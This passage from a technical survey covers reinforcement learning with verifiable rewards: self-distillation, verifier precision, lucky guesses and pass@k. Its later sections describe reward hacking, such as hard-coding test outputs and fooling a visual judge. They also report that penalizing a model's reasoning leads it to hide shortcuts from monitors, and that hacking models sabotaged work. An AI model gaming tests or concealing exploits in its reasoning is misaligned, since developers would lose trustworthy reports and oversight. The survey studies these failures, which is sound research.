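The step lowers the student's accuracy from 50% to 47%, even though the teacher is right 91% of the time. It mainly takes probability away from the second correct solution, and some of that probability goes to trace B. A student that eventually matched the teacher exactly would still reach 91%, but it would have to do so without seeing the solution.

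Agrawal and colleagues identify a second problem, which is that SDPO and OPSD adjust each token using only the disagreement between teacher and student at that position, so they don't penalize an early choice for errors it causes later. In trace B, counting all five visitors together leads to the mistake, but the teacher's predictions may not differ from the student's until several tokens later. Their method, DistIL, also uses later disagreement to adjust earlier tokens. It changes the loss so that, under idealized assumptions, a step towards a better teacher does raise the reward. In their experiments on science, code and mathematics, DistIL outperformed SDPO, OPSD and GRPO.

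### SDPO on problems outside its training set

In the original LiveCodeBench experiment, Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested on the same 131 problems, withholding only half of each problem's test cases from training. Adhinarta and colleagues divided the problems into two equal groups, trained on one and tested on the other. They trained three models for 200 steps, using four random seeds per model. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

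| Model | GRPO, new problems | SDPO, new problems | SDPO, training problems with new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

Most of SDPO's gain carried over to new tests for the same problems, so the model had not just learned to pass particular tests. It learned solutions to those problems without getting better at others. It also wrote fewer distinct programs per problem than a model trained with GRPO.

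These results are compatible with the original ones. At 80 steps, roughly where the original comparison ended, SDPO was still ahead of GRPO on the training problems. GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps on both Qwen models, though not on Olmo. Overfitting also does not undermine the experiment on single hard questions, because the only aim there is to solve the training problem.

Science and tool use showed a similar pattern. After 200 steps, models trained with SDPO and GRPO had nearly the same average accuracy in the areas they were trained on, at 66.1% and 67.0%. But training with SDPO on any one of four sciences lowered average accuracy in the other areas by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by 0.9 to 1.6. When the models were trained on tool use, SDPO instead raised average accuracy elsewhere by 0.9 points and GRPO lowered it by 2.1.

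Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the direction of each method's first update with the GRPO gradient on new problems. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. On programming, GRPO's similarity was 0.12 for Qwen3 8B, 0.07 for Qwen3 14B and 0.42 for Olmo. SDPO's was −0.17, 0.01 and 0.06 for the same three models. On mathematics, the similarity was negative for all 24 OPSD variants they tried on Qwen3 models.

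Hübotter and colleagues acknowledged that SDPO's advantages are biased estimates of what raises reward, but argued that such estimates typically vary less from sample to sample. The new measurements support the second point, because the self-distillation gradients were almost identical across seeds, but this consistency doesn't help when the update is in the wrong direction. The comparison only predicts the effect of a small first step, and it may favour GRPO somewhat because it uses a GRPO gradient to define the right direction. Adhinarta and colleagues did not test newer variants of self-distillation or tasks without an answer check.

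### OPSD with the solution removed

Unlike its student, OPSD's teacher has the solution and uses thinking mode. Adhinarta and colleagues varied these two differences separately. The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3 8B on the same three competitions.

| Teacher's thinking mode | Solution in teacher's prompt | Tested with thinking on | Tested with thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 63.1% | 19.3% |
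| On | Correct solution | 65.0% | 33.1% |
| On | None | 65.3% | 44.6% |
| On | Solution to another problem | 65.1% | 33.2% |
| Off | Correct solution | 64.6% | 19.5% |
| Off | None | 64.5% | 20.4% |
| Off | Solution to another problem | 64.9% | 19.1% |

With thinking mode on during testing, every version gained about the same small amount. With it off, only the versions with a thinking teacher gained much, and showing the teacher the correct solution added nothing. The students had learned to produce long reasoning even when thinking mode was off. In up to 70% of responses, they wrote a stray marker that normally ends a thinking block. Across all models and settings, showing the teacher the correct solution gave the best average in only 3 of 18 comparisons, each time by less than a point.

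Qiu and Agarwal (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*. When tested with thinking off, students scored higher if their teacher had not been given the solution, by 15.2 points on Qwen3 4B and 8.6 points on Qwen3 8B.

Seeing the solution helped the teachers when they wrote answers themselves, raising accuracy from 0–3% to 41–64% on problems that the untrained models had failed 12 times. It also helped them recover when they continued from a student's mistake. But when Qiu and Agarwal asked whether a partial trace was correct so far, teachers with the solution flagged only 13–26% of the traces that contained an error. A model can apparently reach the right answer by following the solution, without working out what was wrong with the student's attempt.

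A stated judgement is a different test from token probabilities, so this result alone doesn't prove that the training signal misses errors. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) cites research suggesting that finding a mistake can require written reasoning. A teacher that only scores tokens does no written reasoning, so its signal might miss some errors.

### Why a correct solution can be a poor hint

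Many problems have several good solutions, and the student's prompt doesn't show which one the teacher was given. Suppose a teacher with trace A in its prompt starts the ticket problem by pricing the adult tickets 90% of the time, and a teacher with the other correct solution does so 10% of the time. If both solutions are equally common in training, the student's best match is 50%. Its KL divergence from either teacher is then 0.37, which more training can't remove.

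Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Self-Distilled RLVR* that this remainder equals the mutual information between the next token and the extra material. The updates it causes cancel out on average, but individual batches still push the student towards details of solutions it can't see. In their experiments on a vision-language model, OPSD's accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The trained model also began to refer to a "reference solution" that wasn't in its prompt. *CEPO* (2026) reports that OPSD and SDPO fell below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks.

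*Learning from Own Solutions* (Shan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where the hints are the model's own correct attempts. The student is drawn towards an average of the different teachers, which may not match any complete solution. In the ticket problem, this average is harmless at the start, where sampling picks one opening, but it can do harm later if the student has started to price the children separately and the teacher favours the other method. A correct attempt may also contain detours and errors that did not affect its answer. Shan and colleagues added self-distillation to GRPO in five ways, and all five did worse than GRPO alone.

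Feedback works better when it follows the student's own steps. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* compares a teacher given a reference solution with one given a step-by-step critique. The critic, a larger model, copies the student's correct steps word for word and replaces the faulty ones. For trace B, it would keep 5 × 12 = 60 and then subtract the children's discount of 18.

When given the reference solution, the teacher lowered the probability of nearly every token, even in a fully correct trace, because the solution was worded differently from the trace. The critique concentrated the penalties around the mistake, but a critique that called a step correct without copying it spread them as widely as the reference solution did. Average accuracy was 35.8% with the critique, 30.6% with the reference solution and 19.7% with GRPO. However, the test set had only 30 problems,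 and each figure comes from the checkpoint that scored best on it.

### Suppressing expressions of doubt

A model that has the solution in its prompt has little need for words such as "wait" or "perhaps". Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted occurrences of ten such words in responses to 100 mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 averaged 183 occurrences in about 13,000 tokens without help, and 9 in about 1,900 tokens with a full solution in the prompt.

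They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses of each kind. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided responses, and to 20.2% after training on the responses written from a solution. Both sets had passed the same answer check, so a correct answer does not guarantee that a response is good training data. A model that learns to write as if it already knew the answer gets less practice at noticing and correcting its mistakes.

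In a smaller experiment, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tested the effect of suppressing expressed doubt without showing models the solution. The models solved problems under an instruction not to express uncertainty and were then fine-tuned on 800 of their correct traces. AIME accuracy fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for one model and from 16.7% to 3.3% for another. The exam has 30 problems, so these drops are two and four problems.

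Hübotter and colleagues present shorter responses as an advantage of SDPO. In their example, a GRPO-trained model writes "wait" 25 times, goes in circles and picks the wrong answer to a chemistry question, while the SDPO-trained model answers correctly with a response one-seventh as long. Kim and colleagues suggest that both findings can be right, because a model can do without much hesitation on a narrow set of similar questions but needs to reconsider on varied or unfamiliar problems. On AIME problems, SDPO lowered the same model's accuracy by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly.

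### Using the teacher only to apportion credit

Several hybrid methods let the answer check decide whether to reinforce or penalize a trace, and use the teacher only to decide how strongly to adjust each token. Yang and colleagues call their version RLSD. If $A$ is the trace's GRPO advantage, and $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the token $y_t$, then

$$\hat{A}_t = A\left[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\right], \qquad w_t = \left(\frac{P_T(y_t)}{P_S(y_t)}\right)^{\mathrm{sign}(A)}$$

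Here $\lambda$ sets the teacher's influence and $\epsilon$ limits it. In trace B, the student gave the mistaken "60" a probability of 70% and the teacher gave it 10%, so $w_t$ is 7. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, clipping reduces this to 1.2, and the token's advantage becomes −1.2 instead of −1. Tokens to which both give the same probability keep an advantage of −1. The teacher cannot turn a penalty into a reward, which limits the damage from a misleading hint. On five benchmarks that combine images and text, RLSD beat GRPO even when GRPO trained for twice as many steps.

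Shan and colleagues' method, SC-GRPO, also multiplies the GRPO update by a weight for each token. The weight is close to zero where the hint does not change the model's prediction. They report average accuracy 8.1% above GRPO's across mathematics, code and agent tasks. For code, they trained and tested on the same problems with different unit tests, a weakness Adhinarta and colleagues also found in SDPO's code result. The mathematics tests used separate problems.

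*A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) identifies the condition under which a teacher produces updates that follow the policy gradient, and trains the teacher towards it. Adding the student's own rewards to the teacher's signal outperformed both distillation methods it was compared with.

Reweighting can't supply a better step when an attempt fails. *H2SD* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore reweights tokens in correct traces but trains directly towards the teacher on incorrect ones. Averaged over puzzles and mathematics, H2SD scored 50.1% on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 36.6% for GRPO, 35.8% for RLSD and 33.4% for OPSD. Nearly all of its lead over GRPO came from the puzzles, as the two were within a point of each other on mathematics. H2SD, RLSD and OPSD used the same hints, written by a stronger model, while GRPO had none. Hints alone can't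 explain H2SD's lead, because RLSD and OPSD still scored below GRPO.

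## What happens when the check accepts the wrong traces

An answer check can accept a wrong trace, such as a faulty program that passes weak tests, or reject a correct one, such as "42 euros" when the answer key contains "42". Filtered self-training teaches the model to imitate whatever the check accepts, so its results depend heavily on check precision, the share of accepted traces that are correct. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, measured the effect of precision by changing only the check.

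### A strict and a lenient test for generated games

Zhou and colleagues had Qwen3-14B write complete video games for Godot, an open-source game engine, from one-paragraph descriptions. A project combines settings, scenes and scripts that refer to one another, so a single faulty script can stop the game from running. After fine-tuning on 111 reference projects, the model wrote eight projects per description. The strict test launched each project and accepted it only if the engine reported no errors. In each round, the researchers then retrained the original model on the reference projects plus the accepted ones. The 25 test tasks came from four game families (horror, rhythm, puzzle and shooter) that did not appear in training.

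| Training | Projects that launch cleanly | Tasks with a clean launch in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Reference projects only | 8.8% | 84% |
| One round, strict test | 13.6% | 88% |
| Two rounds, strict test | 30.9% | 100% |
| Three rounds, strict test | 42.2% | 100% |
| One round, lenient test | 8.6% | 84% |
| Extra copies of reference projects | 5.6% | 84% |

The lenient test opens a project and quits, and it doesn't count a script error as a failure. It accepted 887 of the 888 projects the starting model wrote, but the strict test accepted only 73. Each test supplied 67 extra projects for the first round. Of the 67 from the lenient test, 54 were broken, and the gain disappeared.

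The theory of filtering predicts this. An accepted project carries $\log_2(888/73) \approx 3.6$ bits of information under the strict test and less than 0.002 bits under the lenient one. Training on projects that pass the lenient test is therefore almost the same as training on unfiltered samples, which has no effect on average.

The quality of the data mattered more than the amount. The first round still reached 11.3% with 8 accepted projects instead of 67, and it reached 22.4% with 67 projects from a later, better model.

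A game can launch cleanly without matching its description, and the test checks only the launch. A separate judge, which played no part in training, counted the projects that launched cleanly and matched their descriptions. Training raised their number from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 attempts, a nearly threefold increase, while clean launches rose nearly fivefold.

### Precision in programming

Unit tests allow a finer comparison, because a program can pass some tests and fail others. Zhou and colleagues used introductory problems from APPS and a lightly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, which solved 20.4% of 470 test problems. They built three training sets, each containing 1,300 of the model's own programs. Training on programs that passed every test raised accuracy by 5.2 points. Training on programs that passed at least half the tests, but not all, raised it by 2.1 points. Training on programs that only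 had valid syntax left accuracy unchanged and made the model less likely to find a solution in eight attempts.

In another experiment, they replaced a chosen share of the correct programs with incorrect ones, keeping the problems and the number of programs fixed. The table compares the measured gains with gains exactly proportional to precision.

| Check precision | Gain in accuracy (points) | Proportional gain (points) |
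|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.70 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

Averaged over 23 training runs, the gain rises almost linearly with precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct. When half are correct, the gain is about half as large as when all are, as if each wrong program took up a place in the training set and taught the model nothing. These results come from one small model and one round of training, so on other tasks the slope may differ or the relationship may not be linear.

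Sampling more attempts did not make up for a poor check. Going from 8 to 32 attempts per problem added 1.6 points with the strict check but had no measurable effect with the check that required passing only half the unit tests. With the looser check, 32 attempts did worse than 8 with the strict one.

### False acceptances and false rejections

Zhou and colleagues also compared the two kinds of mistake. They drew 48 attempts per problem and built training sets of equal size. Replacing a quarter of the correct programs with wrong ones lowered the score by 1.58 points. Hiding three quarters of each problem's correct programs from the filter lowered it by 0.03 points, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Correct programs for the same problem are largely interchangeable, so rejecting some of them does little harm.

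This holds only while enough correct attempts remain for every problem. If a model solves each of 20 hard problems 10% of the time and makes eight attempts at each, a perfect check finds at least one correct trace for about 11 of them. If the check wrongly rejects three quarters of correct traces, the effective success rate falls to 2.5%, and only about four problems enter the training set. A check can also be too strict when its tests are unreliable. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Gureja and colleagues (2025), who used tests written by a model and recovered valuable training data by no longer requiring a program to pass all of them.

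### Why the order may change under GRPO

In filtered self-training, a false rejection leaves out one good example, but in GRPO it penalizes a correct attempt. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are correct. With a perfect check, the group has no effect on training. If the check wrongly rejects two of them, those two get an advantage of −1.73 and the other six get +0.58. Random false rejections cancel out over many groups and add only noise. But if the check always rejects the same style of solution, training suppresses that style.

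Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with GRPO, using a check that either rejected a quarter of correct attempts or accepted a quarter of wrong ones. With an accurate check, 48.8% of groups had identical rewards and so had no effect on training. False acceptances reduced this share to 36.7% and false rejections reduced it to 14.1%, so false rejections produced the most updates, many of them misdirected. Judged by the accurate check, the training attempts of the model trained with false rejections scored 0.608, compared with 0.696 for the model trained without errors. On new problems, the model trained with false rejections scored 1.9 points below the one trained with false acceptances, but the uncertainty ranges from 5.1 points below to 1.0 above, so it is unclear which model did better.

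*Rate or Fate?* (2026) provides a formula that helps explain these results. Let $\delta_{FN}$ be the share of correct attempts that the check rejects and $\delta_{FP}$ the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. The average GRPO advantage of correct attempts exceeds that of wrong ones by

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad J = 1 - \delta_{FN} - \delta_{FP}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. $J$ is known as Youden's index. If it is negative, the check accepts wrong attempts more readily than correct ones, and training makes the model worse. Both of Zhou and colleagues' faulty checks have $J = 0.75$, but $\sigma$ depends on how hard the problem is. Putting numbers into the formula gives these differences in advantage:

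| True success rate | Perfect check | Rejects a quarter of correct attempts | Accepts a quarter of wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 2.85 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.60 | 2.85 |

False acceptances do more damage than false rejections on hard problems, because most attempts are wrong and the check has many chances to accept one by mistake. The reverse is true on easy problems. In the GRPO experiment, the models were right on more than half of their attempts at the training problems, and in that range the formula predicts that false rejections do more damage. On harder problems, false acceptances might well do more damage in GRPO, as they do in filtered self-training.

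The formula treats errors as random, and GRPO seems to tolerate random errors fairly well. Zhou and colleagues cite Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), who found that flipping up to 15% of the verdicts at random lowered scores by no more than 2 points. They also cite Egashira and colleagues (2026), who found that systematic errors can make training collapse. Unlike random errors, a systematic error rewards the same wrong behaviour every time.

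### Right answers by luck

A check can grade every answer correctly and still accept bad reasoning. Suppose a model attempts 100 questions with five options each. It solves 50, guesses the rest at random, and writes a plausible trace for every question. It gets 10 of the 50 guesses right, so the check accepts 60 traces, one in six of which ends in a lucky guess. If the model solved only 10 questions, it would guess 18 of the other 90 correctly, and nearly two thirds of the accepted traces would end in lucky guesses.

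Requiring two independent attempts at a question to succeed would help. In the original example, only 2 of the 50 guessed questions would pass, which reduces the share of lucky guesses to about 4%. But a hard question that the model solves by sound reasoning 10% of the time would pass only once in 100 pairs of attempts. Using questions with open numerical answers reduces lucky guesses while rejecting fewer sound solutions. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess almost never succeeds, although a flawed argument can still reach the right number.

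Lucky guesses don't necessarily stop reasoning from improving. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) let $\alpha$ be the probability that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, $\beta$ the same probability for unsound reasoning, and $p_c$ the share of traces with sound reasoning. In large groups, the average advantages under GRPO are

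$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a model reasons soundly on half of its attempts at a five-option question and guesses on the others. Sound attempts always pass the check ($\alpha = 1$), and guesses pass a fifth of the time ($\beta = 0.2$). Lucky guesses and sound solutions both get an advantage of +0.82. Unlucky guesses get −1.22 and are four times as common as lucky ones, so the average advantage of a guess is −0.82. The update therefore favours sound reasoning even though the check uses only the final answer.

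To test this, Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 graded each trace's reasoning several times, and the researchers checked some of the grades by hand. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RLVR beat its starting model by this measure at every number of attempts tested, up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on easier problems. It vanished on Minerva, which has many physics questions, perhaps because all the training problems were math problems with whole-number answers.

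After about 180 steps of Wen and colleagues' own training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning. The answer check can't remove these flaws once every attempt in a group passes. They also acknowledge that the assumption $\alpha > \beta$ can fail. If pretraining has left a model with a faulty habit that happens to give the right answers, RLVR will reinforce it.

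### Reasoning that the model doesn't use

Even correct reasoning may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this with two measures. Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) records how much the trace changes the model's confidence in its eventual answer. They cut the trace off after $k$ tokens, force the model to answer, and note the probability $p_k$ of the answer it gave originally. With $T$ tokens in the whole trace,

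$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k \,\|\, p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. If the model already gives 42 a probability of 0.97 after reading the ticket problem and still gives it 0.97 at the end of the trace, with no change in between, the CIR is zero and the trace made no difference.

Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could recover the answer from the trace. A program deletes the answer from the trace, and a second model, GPT-4o mini, predicts it from the remaining text, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of traces for which the two predictions agree. A trace that still contains "24 + 18" would probably be sufficient, while one that contains only a plan to add up the fares would not.

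Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle. Accuracy generally improved, but CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On 18 tasks, the final CIR was below 0.1, so the model's answer was practically fixed before it wrote the trace.

They then trained the model to answer directly, without any trace. On tasks where both measures were low, direct answers scored within roughly 5 points of reasoning on average. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason was 18 points ahead. Both measures therefore seem to end up low mostly where a model can learn the task without written reasoning, and where an outcome reward gives it no incentive to write anything useful.

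These results are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues. A competition problem usually takes more computation than a model can do before it starts to write, so the answer has to depend on the trace. Many of the puzzles evidently take less, so the model can answer them without relying on the trace. Wen and colleagues also measured whether the reasoning was valid, which is different from whether the model used it.

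Yu and colleagues found two remedies. The first was to fine-tune the model on reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out, and then apply RLVR. They tried this on eight tasks where CIR and SR were close to zero. With 64 traces, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65, compared with about 0.05 and under 0.1 without the traces. Larger sets of traces also tended to raise final accuracy. The second remedy was to add CIR or SR to the reward, which improved both measures without reducing accuracy or requiring traces from a stronger model.

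When SR is part of the reward, a model can exploit it by restating the question in its trace, which makes the original question unnecessary. Yu and colleagues therefore tested the trained models with a stricter version of SR that deletes paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained.

### Checking every step

Process supervision is a more direct way to catch bad reasoning. It grades each step, while outcome supervision grades only the result. It would penalize trace B at the step that halves the adults' fares, and it could reject a lucky guess. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that small models tend to skip steps, invent justifications and carry early arithmetic errors through to the end, so process supervision may help them most. But step labels are expensive, and learned graders can be wrong or exploitable, which is one reason DeepSeek gave up on them for R1.

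Step labels may also add less than they seem to. In theory, verdicts on whole traces can reveal which steps are good, because different traces share steps. If solutions that halve the whole total nearly always fail and solutions that halve only the children's fares usually succeed, a learner can work out which step is to blame. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, turn this into a theorem. They fit a reward for each step so that the step rewards in a trace add up to its total reward. With $n$ traces of $H$ steps, the error in the estimated value of a new policy is at most on the order of

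$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails, and $C$ measures how well the old traces cover the steps that the new policy takes. Outcome supervision therefore needs more data than process supervision by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. Researchers had feared an exponential factor.

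The worry about coverage came from measuring it by whole traces rather than by individual steps. Suppose a solution has ten steps with two options each, and every option is equally likely in the training data. One trace in 1,024 makes all ten correct choices, so the coefficient for whole traces is 1,024. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, each correct choice appears in half of the traces, and $C$ is only 2.

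The result is less reassuring for language models. If a step's situation includes all the text so far, two traces that differ early never reach the same situation again, so $C$ can be as large as the coefficient for whole traces. The comparison between the two kinds of supervision still holds, but both may need an impractical amount of data unless the model can recognize similar steps in different texts.

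Jia and colleagues also show how to derive step rewards from outcomes: each step's reward should be its advantage, the change in the probability of success that the step causes. If the model solves the ticket problem 50% of the time, but only 40% of the time after charging all five visitors the full fare, that step has an advantage of −0.1. Using the 40% as the reward would credit a step that made success less likely, and they prove that this can lead to a worse policy.

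The theorem assumes that the outcome reward is the sum of the step rewards, so a bad step always lowers the total. It therefore doesn't cover lucky guesses, where a bad step still leads to the right answer and no amount of outcome data will reveal it. The theorem is about how much data a learner needs to maximize the outcome, so it gives no reason to think that outcome rewards make each step valid.

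### Exploiting flawed tests

Besides guessing correctly by luck, a model can learn to pass the check reliably without doing the task. This behaviour is called reward hacking. For example, if the tests for a Fibonacci function use only the inputs 0, 1 and 10, a program that stores the three expected outputs will always pass, while one that tries to compute the numbers may fail because of a bug.

Suppose honest attempts pass 60% of the time, and 1% of attempts use a stored table, which always passes but never solves the task. Each exact round of filtering multiplies the odds of the table against an honest attempt by $1/0.6$:

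| Exact rounds | Attempts that use the table | Pass rate | Programs that really work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 60% | 59% |
| 5 | 11% | 65% | 53% |
| 9 | 50% | 80% | 30% |

The measured score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the pass rate would see steady progress. Learned judges have the same weakness. The standard judge for the Godot tasks is a model that looks at the running game. Zhou and colleagues raised the art score it gave by a factor of 1.8 by replacing coloured rectangles with ready-made images, without changing the game's code. Randomly chosen images worked as well as relevant ones.

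Reward hacking can also affect behaviour outside the task. A 2025 Anthropic study, summarized in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found that models that learned to exploit real coding environments also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users in other tests. A reproduction with open models, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found consistent reward hacking but much less consistent misbehaviour elsewhere.

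The reproduction also found that models trained with a KL penalty still learned to exploit the tests, but their reasoning changed to describe a genuine attempt to solve the problem. A likely explanation is that the penalty is small for ordinary problem-solving text, which the original model would have written, and the exploit takes up only a few tokens of code.

*Why do models task game* reports that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro takes shortcuts depends on what it believes about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. Better tests would therefore give the model less reason to expect an exploit to work, as well as rejecting more exploits during training.

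### Training on the written reasoning

Developers can often spot reward hacking by reading the reasoning, where the shortcut frequently appears before the model takes it. They may be tempted to penalize mentions of the shortcut as well. Google estimated the effect of training on the written reasoning by analysing a small run that was not part of any production model.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. In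 a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

Penalising a model for mentioning a shortcut can encourage it to hide the shortcut. Suppose a passing attempt receives a reward of 1, and mentioning a shortcut subtracts 0.5. An attempt that passes by a shortcut then receives 0.5 if the model mentions the shortcut and 1 if it doesn't. Honest attempts that pass half the time also average 0.5. The penalty removes the advantage of open shortcuts over these honest attempts, but hidden shortcuts still receive the highest reward. Without the penalty, both kinds of shortcut receive 1, so the reward doesn't directly favour concealment.

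The results support leaving the reasoning out of the reward, and OpenAI likewise did not want to train o1's traces to look acceptable. Developers can then still use the reasoning to find exploits and repair the tests. This policy conflicts somewhat with process supervision and with Yu and colleagues' added rewards, which both grade the text of the trace. Rewarding valid steps is different from punishing a model for admitting an exploit, and nobody has shown that it leads to the same concealment. But any grader that reads the reasoning gives the model an incentive to write reasoning that scores well.

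The risk is probably greater for models that can easily control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini models score higher than OpenAI's on a test of this ability, so the same pressure might have had a different effect on another company's model. Reasoning can also be incomplete without this pressure. At the start of Google's run, before training had reshaped the text, the model already failed to mention about one in nine of its shortcuts.

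## Whether the method can teach what the starting model could not do

Even a perfect answer check can only score what the model writes. If every attempt at a problem fails, filtered self-training has no correct trace to train on, and GRPO gets no signal from that group of attempts. The model can then improve on that problem only by learning from other problems.

### Possible in principle and reachable in practice

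If a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, eight attempts have a 0.8% chance ($1 - 0.999^8$) of including a correct solution, and 1,024 attempts have a 64% chance. A run that samples eight attempts per visit would need about 125 visits to the problem, on average, to get a correct solution to reinforce.

Progress on easier problems can change these odds. Suppose some problems take one, two or three steps of the same kind, and the model at first gets each step right 10% of the time, but training on one-step problems raises this to 50%.

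| Steps | Success rate before | A success in 8 attempts | Success rate after | A success in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 57% | 50% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 1% | 8% | 25% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 12.5% | 66% |

The model now has a realistic chance of solving the three-step problem, although it has never earned a reward on one. The example assumes that the steps are independent and that combining them takes no extra skill, which is often false.

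Whether a model can already solve a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. In principle, the model could solve the three-step problem from the start, because a language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some probability above zero. But picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would take about $10^{500}$ attempts, on average, to produce a particular 100-token solution. Even a success rate of one in a billion is too low to be useful in practice. If DeepSeek had spent all 5.3 million of R1-Zero's attempts on one such problem, the chance of at least one success would have been about 0.5%.

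### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR.

| Area | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
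| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 14B Qwen model distilled from R1 | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Images with mathematics | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The number of attempts per problem, $k$, ranged from 1 to 128 on most of the mathematics tests and up to 1,024 on the school competitions AIME and AMC. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the starting models overtook them at large $k$. On Minerva, the 32B starting model scored about 9 points higher than the trained model at $k = 128$.

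In a longer run on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the two measures diverged. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 of the problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The early loss is small, and at a similar stage three of the six algorithms tested matched or slightly exceeded the starting model's pass@256. Most of the loss comes later, when single-attempt accuracy is rising slowly.

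The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had not. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of LiveCodeBench problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. By contrast, a 7B model distilled from R1 scored higher than its base model at every $k$. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new reasoning patterns from a teacher, while the RLVR methods of the time mostly made existing solutions easier to sample.

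### Guessing at large k

Pass@k counts any correct answer, however the model reached it. An AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so a blind guess is right 0.1% of the time, and 1,024 independent guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. A model that guesses can therefore score much like one that occasionally reasons its way to the answer.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* disputes Yue and colleagues' conclusion by checking the reasoning as well as the answer. On AIME, the starting model caught up with the trained one when only the answer had to be correct, but the trained model stayed ahead when the reasoning also had to be correct. Its lead is clearest on the 2025 exam, which came out after the starting model's training data ended.

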